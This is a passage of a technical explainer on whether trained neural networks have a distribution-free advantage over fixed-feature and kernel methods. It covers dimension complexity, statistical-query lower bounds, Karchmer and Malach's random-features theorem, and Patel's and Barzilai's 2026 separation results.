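The method takes gradients with respect to the inputs, not the weights, so it needs no backpropagation through layers. It still learns features, because M depends on the labels. Guth and colleagues note that such gradients approximate the weight covariances of trained networks better than input variation alone does.

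The earlier target with equal quadratic and cubic parts shows how this could help. If there are enough examples to learn the quadratic part but not the cubic one, the first predictor is roughly proportional to z² − 1, where z = u·x is the position along the hidden direction. Its gradient is proportional to zu, which points along u or −u. The matrix M is then close to a multiple of uuᵀ, and the next kernel compares inputs mainly by their position along u. Learning the cubic part becomes a problem in one variable, much as it does after a network's first gradient step. This argument is heuristic and requires the first fit to be accurate enough for its gradients to reveal u.

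If methods like this matched trained networks on many problems, that would undermine the claim that gradient descent is necessary, but learned features could still be necessary.

A single matrix M also can't replace the layers of a deep network in every case. In the small grammar above, suppose we represent each letter in a pair by a vector with a single 1. A linear map that gives ab and ca the same output, bb and ac the same output, and ba and cc the same output must also give all four of bb, ac, ba and cc the same output. It therefore can't distinguish the hidden symbols B and C. The kernel may still be able to learn the labels, but it can't simplify the problem by first recovering the groups. Recovering them would take a nonlinear step before the next round of learning, which an additional trained layer provides.

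## Whether the advantage depends on the distribution of the inputs

Training can find the groups in a hierarchy only if the labels are correlated with them. Whether such correlations exist depends on both the target function and the input distribution. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) cites 19 papers that prove trained networks have an advantage over fixed features, and all of them assume a particular input distribution.

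Parities show how much this assumption can matter. In the earlier example, the label is the product of four coordinates out of 100. If every coordinate is equally likely to be +1 or −1, no single coordinate is correlated with the label. If every coordinate is instead +1 with probability 75%, the label times a coordinate averages 0.125 for each of the four relevant coordinates and 0.031 for the others, and several thousand examples are enough to tell the two groups apart.

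*Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) points out that gradient descent can use these correlations too. It finds the relevant coordinates early, much as it does with a staircase function. A network that learns the parity from biased inputs can then predict it on unbiased ones. The paper argues that much of the progress in current machine learning comes from finding good training distributions rather than better algorithms.

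A network's advantage over fixed features might therefore always depend on a convenient input distribution. Distribution-free learning is a stricter test because the same network and training settings must achieve low average error for every input distribution and every target in a given class.

### Dimension complexity

Suppose every function in a class outputs +1 or −1. The class's dimension complexity is the smallest number p for which some list of p features φ(x) allows us to write every function h in the class as

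h(x) = sign(w·φ(x)) for every input x.

The weights w can depend on h, but the features can't. For example, the rules "x is greater than t" for real numbers x have dimension complexity 2, because sign(x − t) needs only the features x and 1. The dimension complexity of parities over d bits grows exponentially with d.

The earlier dimension counts limit how much of a target's variance a kernel can explain with n examples under one input distribution. Dimension complexity does not involve examples or an input distribution, and it requires the right answer at every input.

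It also applies to kernels with infinitely many features. If such a kernel separates the two labels by a wide margin for every target, a random projection onto relatively few dimensions preserves all the signs. A class with a very large dimension complexity therefore has no such kernel.

If the dimension complexity is small and the features are easy to compute, we can learn the class efficiently by fitting a linear classifier to the features. But a large dimension complexity doesn't always make a class hard to learn. For example, if we write the bits of a parity problem as 0 and 1, each correctly labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves these equations quickly.

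Researchers believe that ordinary gradient descent has no such shortcut, and that its running time on parities has a lower limit similar to the dimension complexity. Gradient descent can simulate Gaussian elimination in unusual networks designed for that purpose, so theorists restrict the question to natural ones.

### Statistical queries

Proving that gradient descent fails is difficult, so theorists often study statistical-query algorithms instead. Such an algorithm submits a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the input distribution, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. It has no access to individual examples. Estimating such an average from data to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples.

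A gradient is also an average of this kind, so this is a rough model of noisy gradient descent. However, its predictions of how hard a problem is for gradient descent are sometimes wrong.

Parities are hard to learn in this model because they are all uncorrelated with one another when the inputs are unbiased. The squares of a query's correlations with them therefore add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with the query. For all the others, the same uninformative answer is within the tolerance. If τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 parities, and finding the right one among the 17.3 trillion parities of ten coordinates out of 100 can take about 1.7 billion queries.

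Parities are therefore hard for both fixed features and statistical queries. If the same problems were always hard for both in distribution-free learning, networks that behave like statistical-query algorithms would have no advantage over fixed features in that setting.

### From gradient descent to random features

Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, studied models with p parameters trained by mini-batch gradient descent for T steps, with gradients rounded to multiples of c. They proved that if the trained model's average squared loss is at most 0.1 for every input distribution and every target in a class, then random features can approximate most of the targets, using a number of features polynomial in Tp/c².

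"Approximate" means that some weighted sum of the features has a classification error of at most ε, averaged over random draws of the features, where ε can be any small positive constant. "With high probability" refers to the choice of target, not the training data. One first picks a probability distribution over the targets, and the features can depend on it. The approximation then works for a target drawn from that distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is another small constant.

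The proof has four steps:

1. A statistical-query algorithm with Tp queries can imitate the training run.
2. Because this algorithm succeeds under every input distribution, the class can't contain many functions that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. The largest possible number of such functions, called the statistical-query dimension, is at most of order Tp/c².
3. If we draw a function at random from the class and reverse its sign if necessary, there is a small but useful chance that it predicts the target slightly better than a coin flip.
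4. Boosting, a standard method for combining weak predictors, turns enough of these functions into an accurate weighted sum.

The random features are therefore other functions from the target class, not neurons with random weights. Karchmer and Malach note in the proof that the distribution of the features may vary with the input distribution, so these features are less fixed than those of an ordinary kernel.

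The bound is very loose. It grows as the 24th power of the statistical-query dimension, so doubling that dimension multiplies the bound by about 17 million.

The theorem also requires batches large enough that rounding hides the random error in the gradients. With a million parameters, 100,000 steps, c = 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, each batch needs about 3,000 examples, ignoring constants. Without such a limit on precision, the theorem would be false, because gradient descent on a specially designed model could learn parities.

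Karchmer and Malach interpret the result as a limitation of gradient descent. If a network has to work under every input distribution, it can learn only classes in which most functions have a fairly simple random-feature approximation. On this view, networks need a favourable input distribution to do much better than random features.

### The 2026 open problem

The theorem left open whether fixed features can represent every target exactly. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, posed this as an open problem at a learning-theory conference in summer 2026. They asked about both statistical-query algorithms and networks:

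- Suppose an algorithm learns a class under every distribution with q queries of tolerance τ. Is the dimension complexity at most a constant times q/τ²?
- Suppose stochastic gradient descent does the same in T steps, on a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters. Is the dimension complexity at most a constant times TS?

The product TS is roughly the amount of computation used in training. If the answer to the question about networks were yes, a linear model would never need many more features than the number of computing steps the network needs.

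*VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that develops and checks proofs in learning theory. The system was among the first to work on this problem, but it obtained only partial results. A separate AI agent scored them at no more than 5.25 out of 10 for networks and 3 out of 10 for statistical queries.

The best result for networks covers those with one hidden layer and no biases. If the target always changes sign when the input does, and the error is below 1/(2(n + 1)) for n input bits, then the input bits are themselves sufficient features. For 100 bits, the error must be below about 0.5%. The proof uses the fact that the activation function σ satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so the part of the network's output that changes sign with the input is linear.

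Another result assumes that every hidden neuron keeps its initial on/off pattern throughout training, which largely rules out feature learning. It also bounds only the number of random features needed to represent the targets approximately, not the dimension complexity itself. The best result for statistical queries assumes that the algorithm's average predictions all lie in a low-dimensional space, which is close to assuming the conclusion. All three results rely on assumptions that the open problem doesn't make.

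### Patel's separation for statistical queries

In September 2026, Patel showed in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* that, for statistical queries, the advantage does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. In the paper's learning problem, each input has m³ bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits. Each block has its own unknown condition, which requires certain bits to be 1 and certain others to be 0. The label is +1 if at least one block meets its condition.

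A machine might have m parts, each with m² yes-or-no sensor readings, and an alarm that sounds if any part shows its particular fault pattern. Razborov and Sherstov's earlier work implies that the class of such alarm rules has a dimension complexity of at least 2^(cm), for some constant c > 0.

Patel's algorithm starts with a weak predictor. Suppose there are ten blocks and half of the inputs have the label +1. At least one block must then meet its condition on at least 5% of the inputs. Predicting +1 on those inputs and −1 on all others is correct for the half labelled −1 and for at least another 5%, so it is at least 55% accurate. If the labels are unbalanced, always predicting the more common one also beats chance.

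The condition is hard to find because many positive examples get their label from a different block. Patel handled this with a recent algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues, which finds a predictor almost as accurate as the best single condition. On N bits, it needs about 2^(N^(1/3)) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Each block has m² bits, so the exponent is about m^(2/3). Boosting then combines the weak predictors into an accurate one, using a similar number of queries.

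For large m, 2^(cm) is much larger than any fixed power of 2^(m^(2/3)), so the proposed bound fails. But the algorithm was designed for this class and doesn't train a network.

### A network that learns the same class

In October 2026, Barzilai proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can learn Patel's class under every input distribution. The network has a separate group of hidden neurons for each block. Each group receives the block's bits together with their opposites, so exactly m² of its 2m² inputs equal 1. Training uses the logistic loss and has two stages:

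1. Take a single gradient step on the hidden layer, using one batch of examples. While computing the gradient, add separate random noise to every hidden bias for every example. Use only the sign of the gradient, so each weight rises by 1, falls by 1 or stays the same.
2. Freeze the hidden layer and train the output weights by stochastic gradient descent, with a new example at each step. This is a convex problem.

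The noise occasionally switches a neuron on for a few positive examples and off for the rest of the batch. Only those few examples then affect the neuron's gradient. The step adds 1 to the weight of every input that equals 1 in at least one of them, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Let Z be the set of inputs whose weights don't change. Because the number of inputs equal to 1 is always m², the neuron's weighted sum after the step is

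(a constant) − (the number of inputs in Z that equal 1) + (a small random term).

The neuron now counts the ways in which a block violates its condition. Suppose a block has four bits, and its condition is that bit 1 is 1 and bit 2 is 0. If the noise selects two examples in which the block reads 1010 and 1001, the inputs that are 0 in both are "the opposite of bit 1" and "bit 2". The condition is violated when either of these inputs is 1. The count is 0 for 1011, which meets the condition, 1 for 1110 and 2 for 0110.

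With only the example 1010, Z would also contain "the opposite of bit 3" and "bit 4". The count for 1001 would then be 2, although this block meets the condition. More examples make Z more accurate, but the noise is much less likely to select a larger set of suitable examples. The network must therefore be extremely wide to contain enough useful neurons.

To limit the width, the proof uses an imperfect Z. It is enough for almost all inputs that meet the condition to have a count of at most r, which takes at most about 2m²/r examples. Neurons with different biases can then combine to output almost zero when the count is above r. For the remaining inputs, the small random initial weights make it possible to build a polynomial of degree about √r that is 1 if nothing violates the condition and close to 0 if there are between 1 and r violations.

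Ignoring logarithmic factors, the logarithm of the required width is about m²/r for the examples plus √r for the polynomial. The two terms are equal when r = m^(4/3), and each is then m^(2/3). For m = 1,000, r is 10,000 and both terms are 100. The full bound on the training cost is

exp(O(m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε))),

where ε is the error allowed, compared with at least 2^(cm) fixed features.

The proof shares some limitations with earlier proofs that used staged training. The network's structure also reflects the division into blocks, and the argument needs the injected noise. Barzilai considers the algorithm natural enough to answer the open problem, but leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent without injected noise can do the same. The proof therefore doesn't settle the stricter version of the question, which concerns stochastic gradient descent on a fully connected network.

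### Exact and approximate representations

Barzilai's result is compatible with Karchmer and Malach's because the two concern different kinds of representation. Dimension complexity requires fixed features to represent every target exactly, while the theorem on random features allows a small error and excludes a small share of the targets.

Representing a class of functions exactly can require far more features than approximating most of its functions. Karchmer and Malach give a class of functions on n bits for which exact representation needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/4)) features, for some constant c. A fixed number of features, independent of n, is enough to approximate most functions in the class to a given accuracy.

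Their bound also applies to Patel's class. Patel's algorithm implies that the class has a statistical-query dimension of about exp(m^(2/3)), so most of the targets can be approximated with a number of random features polynomial in that dimension. The table compares the results for m blocks and omits constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents of the last three rows.

| Method | Cost | Result |
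|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, exact | At least 2^(cm) features | Correct for every target at every input |
| Random features (Karchmer and Malach) | exp(m^(2/3)) features | Small error for most targets |
| Statistical queries (Patel) | exp(m^(2/3)) queries | Small error for every target |
| Trained network (Barzilai) | exp(m^(2/3)) operations | Small error for every target |

The comparison is uneven because the network is allowed some error, while the fixed features must be exact. The result answers a question that Feldman and colleagues asked, since they chose dimension complexity as the measure, but it doesn't show that a fixed-feature model with the same small error would need 2^(cm) features. Karchmer and Malach's bound suggests that far fewer would be enough for most targets.

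### A gap in computation rather than in examples

The gap is large but not exponential in the network's running time. If training takes at most R operations, Barzilai's lower bound on the number of fixed features needed is R raised to a power of order (log R)^(1/3). For a trillion operations, (log R)^(1/3) is about 3, so if the constant in the exponent were 1, the bound would be about R³, compared with something like 2^R for an exponential gap.

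The gap also appears only for very large problems. If all the unspecified constants were 1 and the allowed error were 10%, the logarithmic factors would keep the bound on the resources needed to train the network above 2^m until m reached about 300 million, when the inputs would have more than 10²⁵ bits. The theorem therefore shows how the required resources grow, but it doesn't show that a network would have an advantage on a problem of realistic size.

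The result also doesn't show that the network needs fewer examples than a kernel, because the lower bound for fixed features applies to the number of features and sets no minimum number of examples for a kernel method. Patel's class contains at most 3^(m³) functions, because a condition can require each bit to be 1, require it to be 0 or ignore it. For m = 10, about 11,000 examples therefore give a 99% chance of at least 90% accuracy under any input distribution if computation is unlimited, by the formula used for guess and check. The number of examples Barzilai's algorithm uses grows like exp(m^(2/3)), much faster than necessary.

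The theorem also doesn't cover interpolation. The labels contain no noise, and the algorithm doesn't keep training until it fits every example. For m = 10 and an allowed error of 10%, it uses more than 26,000 examples per parameter, even if the unspecified constant is only 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show which of many exact fits gradient descent would reach.
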